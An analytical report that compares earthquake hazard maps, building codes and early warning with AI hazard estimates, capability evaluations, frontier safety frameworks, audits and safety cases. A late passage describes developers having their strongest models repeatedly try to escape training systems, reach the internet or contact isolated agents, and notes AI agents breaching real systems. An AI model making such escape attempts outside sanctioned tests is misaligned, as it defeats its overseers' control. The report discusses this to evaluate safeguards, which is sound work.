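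For earthquakes outside the recurring patterns, the mapmakers had based each region's maximum magnitude on the largest earthquake on record. Fujiwara and colleagues say some people had warned that this could underestimate the danger, but many others opposed a higher limit. According to a theory from 1980, magnitude 9 earthquakes happen only where young seafloor sinks quickly beneath another plate, which seemed to rule them out off Tohoku. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted this theory. Geologists had also found sediment from a huge tsunami in 869, but the mapmakers had not yet used this evidence.

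Fujiwara and colleagues later calculated what the model would have given if it had included such earthquakes. Assuming an average interval of 600 years, and with 561 years having passed since the last one, the chance of another in the 30 years from the start of 2011 would have been about 15%. A constant rate with the same average interval would have given about 5%.

The official forecasts did contain one useful warning, a 20% chance over 30 years of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Japan Trench that would generate a large tsunami. Fujiwara and colleagues think that preparing for it might have saved some of those who died in 2011, especially from Fukushima southwards. Better estimates would also have helped.

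### The dispute over hazard maps

Stein and colleagues argued that such failures were too common to be explained by bad luck alone. The 2010 Haiti earthquake also struck a fault that mapmakers had rated as low hazard. In February 2011, the shaking in Christchurch, New Zealand, was much stronger than the map allowed for over a 10,000-year period. Stein and colleagues attributed the failures to wrong theories of how faults behave, poor assumptions about particular faults, missing or neglected data, and chance.

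They asked mapmakers to publish the uncertainty in their estimates. In their comparison for the New Madrid zone, different assumptions about earthquake size, timing and shaking changed the estimated hazard at Memphis and St Louis by a factor of more than three. A builder who sees only one map can't tell how much the estimate depends on those assumptions.

They also wanted mapmakers to test each map against a simple alternative, such as one with the same hazard everywhere. Their proposed score is 1 − *E*(map)/*E*(uniform), where *E* is the average squared difference between the mapped shaking and the strongest shaking recorded afterwards. A positive score means the detailed map did better. They suspected that Japan's map would score below zero, because the earthquakes that killed ten or more people since 1979 had occurred in areas of relatively low mapped hazard.

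Geller (2011) and Stein and colleagues (2011) had already used that pattern to argue that Japan should discard the map and the methods behind it. Hanks, Beroza and Toda replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (2012) that these critics had confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake.

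The distinction matters because shaking will sometimes exceed the level shown on even a correct hazard map. If a 475-year map covers 10,000 towns, about 21 towns a year should, on average, experience shaking above the mapped level, often several in the same earthquake. Anyone who looks only at destructive earthquakes will find such towns even if the map is perfect, a bias Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Deaths also reflect risk, not only hazard, and much of the damage in 2011 came from the tsunami, which a map of shaking does not cover.

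Hanks and colleagues therefore make the stronger case that the method should be kept, but its maps still need testing. If shaking in towns exceeds the mapped level more often than the stated rate, the map is wrong, and the only way to find out is to count how often this happens. That can take centuries for one region, though Stein and colleagues suggest combining records from several regions.

Wong defended the method and blamed its inputs. He argued that Japanese experts had relied too heavily on a historical record of about 1,000 years. American guidelines from 1997 tell analysts to include the full range of scientifically defensible views, which they do with a logic tree that gives each view a weight and combines the results. Wong argued that following these guidelines would have led the experts to include a magnitude 9 earthquake.

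He is probably right, but including the possibility might not have changed the map much. Suppose that experts had given 10% weight to the view that a magnitude 9 earthquake occurs every 600 years and would certainly cause the shaking in question. This adds one exceedance every 6,000 years. At a place with a 30,000-year return period, the estimated hazard becomes six times as high, but the chance over 30 years is still only 0.6%. Planners who saw only the combined figure might have done nothing, but if they had also seen the minority view, they could have asked what such an earthquake would do.

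Some critics would drop probabilities from the design of important buildings. *Seismic Rigoletto* (2023), a review that favours a rival method, recommends designing at least public buildings and infrastructure for the strong earthquakes that local geology and history allow, however unlikely they are. This avoids errors in estimating how often earthquakes happen, but it still requires the right maximum size, which was set too low at Tohoku. As Stein and colleagues point out, any map that ruled out magnitude 9 would have underestimated what happened there, regardless of method.

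### What an AI hazard estimate could rest on

An AI hazard estimate would give the expected frequency of harmful events of a stated severity, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. Analysts would not need to predict which hospital would be attacked or when. They could base the estimate on past incidents, expert judgement, models of how harm comes about, and capability evaluations.

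Counts of AI incidents are the counterpart of an earthquake catalogue. They are useful for common, minor failures, but a short record is a poor guide to rare and severe ones. Stein and colleagues describe simulations in which the record was half as long as the average interval between large earthquakes. No large earthquake appeared in 46% of the simulated records, and the rest made large earthquakes look at least twice as frequent as they were. A few years of AI incident counts could likewise make severe failures look rarer or more frequent than they are.

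A company may never notice or disclose an AI failure, whereas instruments detect most large earthquakes whether or not anyone reports them. An increase in AI incident reports could mean more failures, more users or more willingness to report. Analysts would also need evidence that small and large AI incidents follow a pattern like the Gutenberg–Richter law before they could estimate the number of disasters from the number of minor incidents.

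Expert judgement can cover events that have not happened yet, but experts are often too confident. Stein and colleagues cite research across many fields in which 20 to 45% of actual results fell outside ranges that experts had considered 98% certain to contain them. Averaging experts' estimates can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel expects a disaster once in 10 years and half expects it once in 1,000, publishing both views would be more informative than publishing the average rate of about once in 20 years, which nobody on the panel believes.

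A risk model breaks the problem into parts, as Cornell did. Suppose that criminals with AI assistance make 200 serious attempts a year on a country's hospitals, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of shutting one down for a week. That gives 0.1 shutdowns a year. Suppose also that AI agents carry out a million tasks a year on hospital systems, each with a 1 in 20 million chance of causing such a shutdown by mistake. That adds 0.05, for a total of 0.15 a year, or one shutdown about every seven years. These figures are invented, but a real model would have the same structure. It would also help people choose precautions. In this example, halving the criminals' chance of success would prevent as many shutdowns as eliminating the agents' mistakes.

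The hazard model could still contain the same mistake made off Tohoku, where experts expected each stretch of fault to break separately. Thousands of AI agents may be copies of one AI model and share the same flaw, so many could fail at once. Even if the estimated average number of failures is correct, a country that expects to lose one hospital's computers every few years could lose those of dozens of hospitals on the same day. Analysts therefore have to estimate how failures might spread or coincide, as well as how often each occurs.

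### Why evaluations resemble hazard estimates

Capability evaluations can supply some of the numbers in such a model. If testers find that an AI model can break into a realistic practice network, analysts have reason to raise their estimate of an attacker's chance of success. They may also have to allow for more severe attacks, just as seismologists allow for larger earthquakes when they find that a fault can produce them.

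An evaluation of an AI model is closer to a hazard estimate than to a precursor. Like finding an active fault under a city, it can identify a danger but not when an attack will happen, because the model's test score is the same on the day before an attack as on any other day. It is only one input to a hazard estimate, since it does not show how many people will attempt an attack or which targets they will choose.

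The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results in April and May 2026 from cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. Those results were a reason for standing precautions from the day they appeared. In July, AI agents breached real computer systems. The earlier results were not a missed precursor, because nobody could have predicted a breach in July from a score on a practice network, and the score would have been just as valid if the breach had come a year later.

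Testers can follow evaluation scores from one model to the next and project when a model will reach some dangerous level of skill. These projections are useful for planning, but the date of an attack also depends on who gets access to the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

AI testers have an advantage over seismologists, who cannot make a fault slip to see how large an earthquake it can produce. Testers can have a model attempt the same attack many times, changing one condition at a time. But a model that fails today may still succeed with better tools or more attempts, so a low score does not prove that it is safe, just as the lack of recorded earthquakes on the Longmenshan fault did not prove that the fault was safe. Whether developers can trust evaluations at all is a separate dispute.

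### What happens when the rate changes

Faults change so slowly that a constant earthquake rate is often a reasonable assumption for the life of a building, but AI models and the number of people using them can change a great deal in a year. Cornell's method can accommodate this if the analyst adds up the different rates over the period instead of multiplying a constant rate by the number of years.

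If the expected number of harmful events doubles each year, the expected total over five years is 31 times the first year's number (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), compared with 5 times at a constant rate. More than half of the expected events fall in the final year.

The effect on a rare event is just as large. If the rate starts at 0.02 a year, an analyst who assumes it is constant will call this a 50-year event and put the chance of at least one in five years at about 10%. If the rate doubles annually, that chance is about 46%, and the expected number of events reaches one during the sixth year. A return period calculated from the first year's rate would badly mislead planners.

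Past averages would mislead insurers if the number of events doubled each year. Starting from one event in the first year, the first five years would average 6.2 events a year, but the sixth would have 32. An insurer who set the sixth year's premium from the five-year average would allow for less than a fifth of the claims.

Annual doubling is only an illustration. Even if AI capabilities doubled every year, harm might grow more slowly because defenders also use AI and developers add safeguards, or faster because more people gain access. Analysts would do better to track the number of attempts and the chance of success separately, since a rise in one can offset a fall in the other in a combined figure.

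An AI hazard estimate also needs an expiry date. Wong found that American seismic hazard results stay stable for at most one to two decades, mostly because the science advances, since the faults change little. If the rate of harmful AI events doubled every year, an estimate would be half the true rate after one year and a thirty-second of it after five. Developers and governments would have to revise it at least once a year, and whenever a much more capable model came into use.

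## Building codes and other requirements that apply at all times

A hazard estimate saves lives only if people build for the hazard, and most builders do so because a building code requires it. A code applies at all times, so it does not depend on anyone spotting a sign of danger. It covers every new building from the day it takes effect, and the owner pays for the extra strength once, during construction.

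The drawback is that many owners pay for protection they will never need. A code has to be cheap enough to apply to every building in a seismic area, so its writers must decide how much damage to accept.

### How a code turns a hazard estimate into a building

In most of the United States, engineers follow the International Building Code, which takes its earthquake rules from the ASCE 7 standard. *New “Risk-Targeted” Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), a bulletin from the federal earthquake programme NEHRP, describes how engineers find the building site on a map and read off the level of shaking that the design must allow for.

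The engineer uses that level and the weight of the building to calculate the sideways force the structure must resist. Making an ordinary building strong enough to withstand severe shaking undamaged would cost more than most owners would pay. The code therefore permits a much smaller design force if the structure is ductile, meaning it can bend a long way without breaking. For the most ductile steel frames, the force is divided by eight. Such a frame absorbs energy in a severe earthquake by bending permanently. The building may be ruined, but the people inside should be able to walk out.

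Brick, stone and mud walls have very little of this flexibility. In the textbook chapter *Forecasting and Mitigating Earthquakes*, Wilson attributes many of the largest death tolls to poorly built structures and contrasts these buildings with wooden houses, which may be uninhabitable after an earthquake but rarely crush anyone. Engineers can also add diagonal braces, or put rubber pads under a building to absorb some of the motion.

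Wilson adds that a strong code also needs enforcement. A concrete column's ductility depends largely on steel hoops inside it, which are hidden once the concrete has set. Someone independent of the builder has to check the drawings and then visit the site while the steel is still visible. Otherwise a builder can leave out some of the steel without anyone knowing until an earthquake.

A new code also does not protect existing buildings. Their owners have to retrofit them, which means strengthening them to resist shaking that the original builders did not allow for. One common weakness is a soft storey, a ground floor with wide openings for garages or shops and too little wall to resist sideways force.

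### A 1% chance of collapse in 50 years

American codes allow some risk that a new building will collapse in an earthquake. Since the 2010 edition of ASCE 7, the design maps have been based, at most locations, on a target of about a 1% chance of collapse within 50 years, the building's assumed lifespan.

To get from the hazard estimate to the risk of collapse, analysts multiply how often the site experiences each level of shaking by the chance that shaking at that level would cause a collapse, then add the results. This invented example uses three bands of shaking, defined relative to the level on the design map.

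| Shaking, relative to the mapped level | Times per year | Chance of collapse each time | Collapses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the level to the full level | 0.0020 | 3% | 0.00006 |
| 1 to 1.5 times the level | 0.0003 | 20% | 0.00006 |
| More than 1.5 times the level | 0.00016 | 50% | 0.00008 |
| Total | | | 0.00020 |

Over 50 years, a rate of 0.0002 a year gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. Shaking below the mapped level accounts for 30% of the danger in this example, because it is relatively common and some buildings are weaker than their designers intended.

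Engineers use computer models to estimate the chance that a building will collapse. NEHRP describes a study, completed in 2009, in which engineers simulated thousands of collapses to find how the probability of collapse rises with the strength of shaking.

Under earlier maps, every place had the same probability of shaking beyond the mapped level, but buildings still had different chances of collapse because regions differ in how often earthquakes occur and how seismic waves travel. When the maps changed, the forces that engineers had to design for fell by as much as 30% around New Madrid and along the coasts of South Carolina and Oregon. Around Sacramento, the mapped values rose by about 20%. The western states had already roughly met the 1% target under the old maps, so the target seems to be based more on existing practice than on a new decision about how many deaths to tolerate.

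A second target limits the chance of collapse if shaking at the mapped level occurs. STRUCTURE magazine's *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives* gives this limit as 10% for ordinary buildings, including partial collapses, and 3% for essential ones such as hospitals. In a city with 10,000 ordinary buildings that only just meet both targets, about 100 would collapse in an average 50-year period. But if one earthquake shook the whole city at the mapped level, about 1,000 could collapse on the same day.

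Engineers call the aim of such codes "life safety", which does not mean that everyone will survive. *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a page by the engineering software company ideCAD, lists a 25% chance under the 2016 edition of ASCE 7 that an ordinary building will fail in a way that could endanger individual lives, again under mapped shaking. Gearoid Reidy, a columnist who wrote about American codes after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, cites a research centre's finding that life safety is "likely" in an earthquake of the expected strength but only possible at the upper limit of the design. The code does not guarantee that anyone can use or repair the building afterwards.

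### Chile, Haiti and Turkey

Two earthquakes in early 2010 seem to show how much a building code can achieve. On 12 January a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince, Haiti, which had no national building code in force. Estimates of the death toll range from under 100,000 to more than 300,000. On 27 February a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile, which had enforced earthquake rules for decades. The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy and killed a little over 500 people, many of them in the tsunami.

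The difference in energy exaggerates the contrast. The Haitian earthquake began about 13 kilometres below ground and 25 kilometres from Port-au-Prince, whereas the Chilean one began about 35 kilometres down and 100 kilometres from Concepción. Cornell's Californian formula for intensity, which treats an earthquake as a single point, gives about 10.2 for Port-au-Prince and 9.5 for Concepción. But the Chilean rupture was some 500 kilometres long, and parts of it were much closer to Concepción. The formula therefore shows at most that shaking in the two cities may have been similar.

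Wealth is harder to allow for, because comparing two countries cannot separate the effect of a code from the effect of the money that pays for compliance. Income per person in Chile was about ten times as high as in Haiti, so Chileans could better afford steel, engineers, inspectors and hospitals. Chilean law also gives companies a reason to comply by making the first seller of a building liable for structural faults for ten years. Even so, a recently built 15-storey block in Concepción toppled and killed eight people.

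Turkey is a useful third case because it is far richer than Haiti and had a modern code, which Reidy says was based on American codes. In February 2023, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 killed more than 50,000 people there and destroyed over 300,000 apartments. Reidy reports accusations of corruption in construction and enforcement. He also points to a 2019 amnesty that seems to have let builders pay a fine instead of meeting the standards.

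President Erdogan said that preparing for such a disaster was impossible. He was partly right, because shaking in some towns exceeded the level in the code, and some buildings would probably have collapsed even if their builders had followed every rule. To find out how many, investigators would have to compare buildings that met the code with nearby ones that did not. But the state chose to grant the amnesty, which left people living in buildings that it knew might be substandard.

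Japan revised its building code in 1981, after a 1978 earthquake damaged many houses. Reidy reports that shaking caused fewer than 5% of the roughly 20,000 deaths in the 2011 Tohoku disaster, and credits tougher building standards. The percentage is low partly because the tsunami killed so many people and the fault was offshore. Still, fewer than 1,000 deaths from shaking in a magnitude 9 earthquake is strong evidence that Japan's buildings protected people.

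### What modern codes cost and save

The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit organisation, estimated in *Mitigation Saves* (2019) that common earthquake requirements save $12 for every $1 they cost.

According to ENR (2019), a construction magazine, the study behind that ratio compared places that had adopted up-to-date codes with places still using codes from the 1990s. The $12 is therefore the return on improving codes that were already fairly good, rather than on having a code at all. The benefits include avoided deaths and injuries, as the International Code Council (2019) explains, so the result depends partly on the dollar value that analysts give to a life.

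The benefit-cost ratio also depends on the discount rate, which analysts use to reduce the value of future savings. If a stronger building saves the same amount every year for 75 years, the total is worth about 2.7 times as much at a 2% rate as at 7%. A ratio of 12 to 1 at 2% would be about 4.4 to 1 at 7%.

The International Code Council writes the codes and helped pay for earlier editions of the study. NIBS's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) also lists council staff among the reviewers of its work on code adoption. NIBS says that the study was independent and that funders supplied only data and expertise. The council's role is a reason to want other estimates, but the benefit-cost ratio is high enough that even a large error would leave the codes worth their cost.

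NIBS found a return of 13 to 1 for retrofitting older buildings but only 4 to 1 for building new ones to exceed the code. This suggests that strengthening the weakest buildings can be a better use of money than improving those that already meet a good standard.

### Requirements that wait for a test result

Frontier safety frameworks usually differ from building codes because they add safeguards when an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm and is subject to further requirements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,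 found that the policies it compared also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

Such a safeguard depends on a sign of capability, though not of imminent harm. If testers underestimate the model, the safeguard never takes effect. Even a correct result may leave too little time to act on it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was applying its strictest security to work on Astra, its most advanced model family, because it had determined that the models might have critical cyber capability. A significant number of computing jobs did not meet the standard, and OpenAI kept them paused until it could move them to more secure systems. If it had required that level of security from the start, it would have had less to rebuild after the finding.

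Building codes partly share this problem, because the strength they require depends on a hazard estimate that can be far too low, as it was at Wenchuan. But a code still sets a minimum for every building it covers, while a framework based only on thresholds may require nothing extra of a model that scores just below a threshold.

There is a good case for some triggered requirements, because applying the strictest security to every small model would waste money and slow harmless research. The toughest American earthquake rules likewise apply only where the strongest shaking is expected. A developer could set minimum requirements for all its models and add more for the most capable ones.

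OpenAI's proposals for regulation still centre on thresholds. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, the company proposed in December 2026 that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level. It would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without moving closer to the threshold.

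### AI measures that could apply all the time

Several AI precautions can work like a building code, because they do not depend on any test of what a model can do.

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Earthquake counterpart | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline security | All of a developer's models and research systems | Minimum strength for every building | Attackers find a route that the rules do not cover |
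| Hardened software and infrastructure | Hospitals, banks, power grids and other likely targets | Retrofit of weak buildings | Old systems stay in use |
| DNA synthesis screening | Every order for custom-made DNA | Checks on building materials | Buyers turn to a supplier that does not screen |
| Independent audit | Each large developer, every year | Building inspection | The auditor checks compliance with a weak policy |
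| Safety case before training continues | Each frontier training run | An engineer's calculations for a building permit | The argument rests on an untested assumption |

Hardened software is the closest equivalent to a building code because it makes the target less vulnerable. A hospital that repairs known flaws, limits what each account can do and keeps its backups offline is better protected against a human criminal, an AI agent acting by mistake and a model from a developer that ignores every safety rule, even if nobody knows in advance which one it will face.

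DNA screening protects people in a similar way. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This would make it harder to produce a biological weapon, whether or not an AI model helped design it. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, and companies need to keep improving their methods because someone could use AI to design a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any they check for.

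Developers can also impose standing rules on themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier models should train with no live internet access. This rule applies whether or not a model has shown signs of misbehaviour.

### Audits and safety cases

Illinois was the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) explains that the audits start in 2028 and cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that violations of the Act carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones.

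The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, would require an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor would examine the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer had substantially complied. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, and would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

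The audit is a standing precaution because it happens every year, regardless of how dangerous the models appear. But the policy the auditor checks is still based on thresholds. The bill requires each large developer to describe how it defines capability thresholds and applies safeguards according to the results, but does not specify how strong those safeguards must be. A building inspector compares a column with a public standard, whereas this auditor would mostly compare a developer's conduct with its own document. That could expose broken promises, but a developer that promised little could pass easily.

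A safety case requires more of the developer than a threshold policy does. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use such arguments to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer has to make this argument before it proceeds, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead, whereas a lack of evidence of danger can count in favor of going ahead under a threshold policy.

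On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

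In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that fully following the guidelines would be a vast improvement, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. By his account, the approvals come from OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist, and he would like to add the board and members of the technical staff. Few cities would let a developer approve its own tower block, but even with these additions OpenAI would be approving its own work.

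### What could replace the engineer's model of failure

An engineer can argue that a building is safe because decades of laboratory tests and damaged buildings have shown how columns and walls fail. The calculated probabilities of collapse are less certain than they look. ideCAD reproduces a caution that the reliability targets in ASCE 7-10 are "notional values" which neither experience nor in-depth analysis has validated. Even if the true chance of collapse is 5% or 20% instead of 10%, engineers know which details raise or lower it.

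AI developers have no comparable theory of how a safeguard fails. Their closest equivalent to a laboratory test is red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI says it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

If 3,000 such attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 1 in 1,000. That would still allow up to 1,000 escapes in a million attempts. The estimate also holds only if later attempts resemble the tests, and they may not. Unlike an earthquake, a criminal or an AI agent may search for a weak point by trying one route after another. A wall that withstands strong shaking will nearly always withstand weaker shaking, but software that has blocked thousands of sophisticated attacks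 can still fail against a simple one that nobody tried.

Several layers of protection help less when a single flaw can defeat them all. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together once in a million. But if a shared flaw, such as a stolen administrator's password, defeats all three once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about a thousand times as often. A useful safety case would have to identify such shared flaws and explain why the remaining ones are rare.

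Until there is a better theory, developers have reason to prefer safeguards that outsiders can understand and inspect. An auditor can check that a computer cluster has no route to the internet by tracing its cables and network settings, but nobody can yet inspect a model's intentions this way. A safety case that relies mainly on isolation is therefore easier to test than one that relies on the model's good behaviour, although isolation cannot protect people once the model is in public use.

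### How quickly fixed rules age

The strongest practical objection to a code for AI is that the technology may change before the rules do. A new edition of the International Building Code comes out every three years, and ASCE updates or reaffirms its standards every five or six. NIBS's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* describes a committee that began work in January 2015 on rules for design maps that would enter the code in 2024.

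AI rules have gone out of date much faster. In August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. The first audits under the Illinois law will come about a year and a half after the governor signed it, and developers may have replaced their models several times by then.

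Outdated rules also do more damage in AI than in construction. A well-maintained building that met the code in 1990 resists an earthquake about as well today as it did then. A computer system that met a good security standard in 1990 would offer almost no protection now, because attackers learn new methods. Developers therefore have to retrofit software continuously, and they cannot retrofit copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

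Capability thresholds also go out of date, as the trouble with perplexity shows, so the objection is not a reason to rely on triggers instead. A better answer is to specify the required result and let the method change. American engineers can keep the 1% target when new research alters the maps. A rule that training systems must have no route to the live internet could still work after several generations of equipment, while a rule that named a particular firewall could be obsolete within a year. However, the auditor then has to judge whether the developer has achieved the result, which takes more skill than checking a list of products.

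Someone also has to keep the methods up to date. The Illinois bill requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Building codes are updated much more slowly, but the bill leaves each developer free to weaken its own rules. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027. The International Code Council is also private, and its codes bind builders only where a government adopts them.

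## How earthquake early warning works and where it fails

Unlike a building code, an early warning system has to detect each earthquake after it begins, which may leave a few seconds for someone to get under a table or for a train to slow down. USGS runs the ShakeAlert system in California, Oregon and Washington with several universities and other partners.

### From the first P-wave to a phone

*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues) describes the software that went live in March 2024. About 1,400 seismic stations send readings to four processing centres. Once P-waves have reached at least four stations, a program called EPIC works out where the earthquake started from the arrival times and estimates its magnitude from the size of the waves. For a shallow earthquake in an area with many stations, ShakeAlert usually publishes its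 first message 4 to 6 seconds after the rupture starts.

EPIC uses only about the first four seconds of P-waves from each station, so it cannot track an earthquake that keeps growing. Two other programs, FinDer and GFAST-PGD, can. FinDer uses the pattern of strong shaking to estimate which stretch of fault has broken. GFAST-PGD uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, and contributes only once it estimates a magnitude of 7 or more.

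ShakeAlert then estimates the shaking from the earthquake's magnitude and distance, much as hazard analysts do, and draws a boundary around the area predicted to reach each level of intensity. These estimates are typical values for a whole area, so shaking at a particular house may be much stronger or weaker.

Nobody checks the message before it goes out, because there is no time. The software publishes it if the estimated magnitude and intensity are high enough, and each alerting service then applies its own thresholds.

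| Service | Minimum estimated magnitude | Minimum predicted intensity |
|---|---|---|
| MyShake phone app | 4.5 | III (weak) |
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones without an app | 5.0 | IV (light) |
| Android "Be Aware", a quiet notification | 4.5 | III (weak) |
| Android "Take Action", a loud alarm | 4.5 | V (moderate) |

The State of California's *California Earthquake Early Warning* lists the same thresholds for MyShake and Wireless Emergency Alerts. Google has since added a middle level called "Be Ready", according to Digital Trends' *Google is bringing Android earthquake alerts to more than 200 regions*.

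An earthquake that barely meets these thresholds rarely does any damage. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* that the magnitude threshold of 4.5 is deliberately low to allow for earthquakes whose magnitude the system underestimates.

The first estimate can also be much too high. In February 2024, ShakeAlert first estimated a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near El Centro, California, as magnitude 5.8. To limit the effect of such errors, the system sends no alerts beyond 100 kilometres during the first five seconds, while more data come in. Without this limit, app alerts for the El Centro earthquake would have reached Los Angeles.

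The message still has to reach people, which can take less than a second over a fast internet connection. MyShake alerts have taken 2 to 5 seconds to arrive, while Wireless Emergency Alerts took from 4 seconds to tens of seconds in 2019.

Some messages go straight to machines. Metrolink, a commuter railway in southern California, has linked ShakeAlert to its train control system, so trains can slow or stop without waiting for a driver to react. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in April 2025 halted three trains.

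### Where the alert comes too late

For example, suppose the nearest sensor is 10 kilometres from where an earthquake starts. P-waves travelling at 6 kilometres per second reach it after 1.7 seconds. If processing takes 4 seconds and delivery takes 3, the alert reaches phones 8.7 seconds after the earthquake begins.

The more damaging S-waves take *d*/3.5 seconds to travel *d* kilometres, so the warning time at that distance is *d*/3.5 − 8.7 seconds.

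| Distance from the start of the earthquake | Arrival of S-waves | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5.7 s | None (alert 3 s late) |
| 30 km | 8.6 s | None (alert just too late) |
| 48 km | 13.7 s | 5 s |
| 60 km | 17.1 s | 8.5 s |
| 83 km | 23.7 s | 15 s |
| 100 km | 28.6 s | 20 s |

Everyone within about 30 kilometres, an area seismologists call the late-alert zone, gets the alert too late. McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, so some people outside the zone also have too little time. In this example, someone who needs 15 seconds would have to be at least 83 kilometres away.

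Delivering alerts in one second instead of three would shrink the late-alert zone to a radius of about 23 kilometres and cut its area by about 40%. But even a sensor at the epicentre would save less than two seconds, so adding stations has limited value where the network is already dense.

The late-alert zone often includes the places with the worst shaking. McGuire and colleagues tested ShakeAlert on records of past earthquakes and found that the zone usually extends about 30 kilometres from the epicentre, the point on the surface above where the rupture starts. In earthquakes on the US West Coast and in the crust beneath Japan, the zone contained roughly 70% of the sites with shaking of intensity VIII to X.

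Soft ground and the direction of the rupture can, however, make shaking severe far from the epicentre. In a simulation of the 2003 magnitude 8.3 Tokachi-Oki earthquake off Japan, one site more than 120 kilometres from the epicentre had intensity IX shaking and could have had over 40 seconds of warning.

### Why a long warning requires alerts for weak shaking

Unlike in the example, the first message may not be enough to trigger an alert, because a very large earthquake looks much like a smaller one at first. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* found no way to use the first 3 to 5 seconds of P-waves to distinguish the sizes of earthquakes above magnitude 7.5. An earlier study with far fewer records had suggested that this was possible. Geller and colleagues had cited this initial similarity as an obstacle to prediction, and it also limits early warning.

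In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning would be possible if computers and phone networks caused no delay. They assumed that the system could always measure how far the rupture had spread but could not predict how far it would go.

Strong shaking comes only from an earthquake that is very close or very large. A close earthquake leaves little time before the S-waves arrive, and a large one takes time to grow. Ruptures tend to build up and die down at similar rates, so Minson and colleagues assumed that the warning system could recognise an earthquake's magnitude halfway through the rupture.

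Suppose someone 100 kilometres from an earthquake wants an alert for light shaking, at 2% of *g*. The earthquake would have to reach about magnitude 6.7 to cause that much shaking there, which the system could detect after 4 seconds. S-waves take almost 29 seconds to travel that far, leaving about 25 seconds of warning.

Suppose someone 65 kilometres away wants an alert only for shaking above 10% of *g*. The system would have to wait about 18 seconds before it could detect that a magnitude 8 earthquake was developing, and S-waves would arrive less than a second later.

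Minson and colleagues also considered a favourable case for San Francisco, in which a magnitude 8 earthquake starts far to the north and the rupture travels along the San Andreas fault towards the city. Four seconds after the start, the earthquake has reached magnitude 6, and only the small city of Ukiah can expect more than light shaking. At 20 seconds it has reached magnitude 7, but the predicted shaking in San Francisco is only 2% of *g*. The prediction reaches 20% of *g* at about 67 seconds.

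| Predicted shaking that triggers an alert in San Francisco | Warning before shaking of that strength |
|---|---|
| 2% of *g* | 48 s |
| 5% of *g* | 33 s |
| 10% of *g* | 19 s |
| 20% of *g* | 8 s |

People who want the longest warning must accept alerts when the system predicts only light shaking. Most earthquakes that start in the same place stop before they get near the city, so most of those alerts will be unnecessary.

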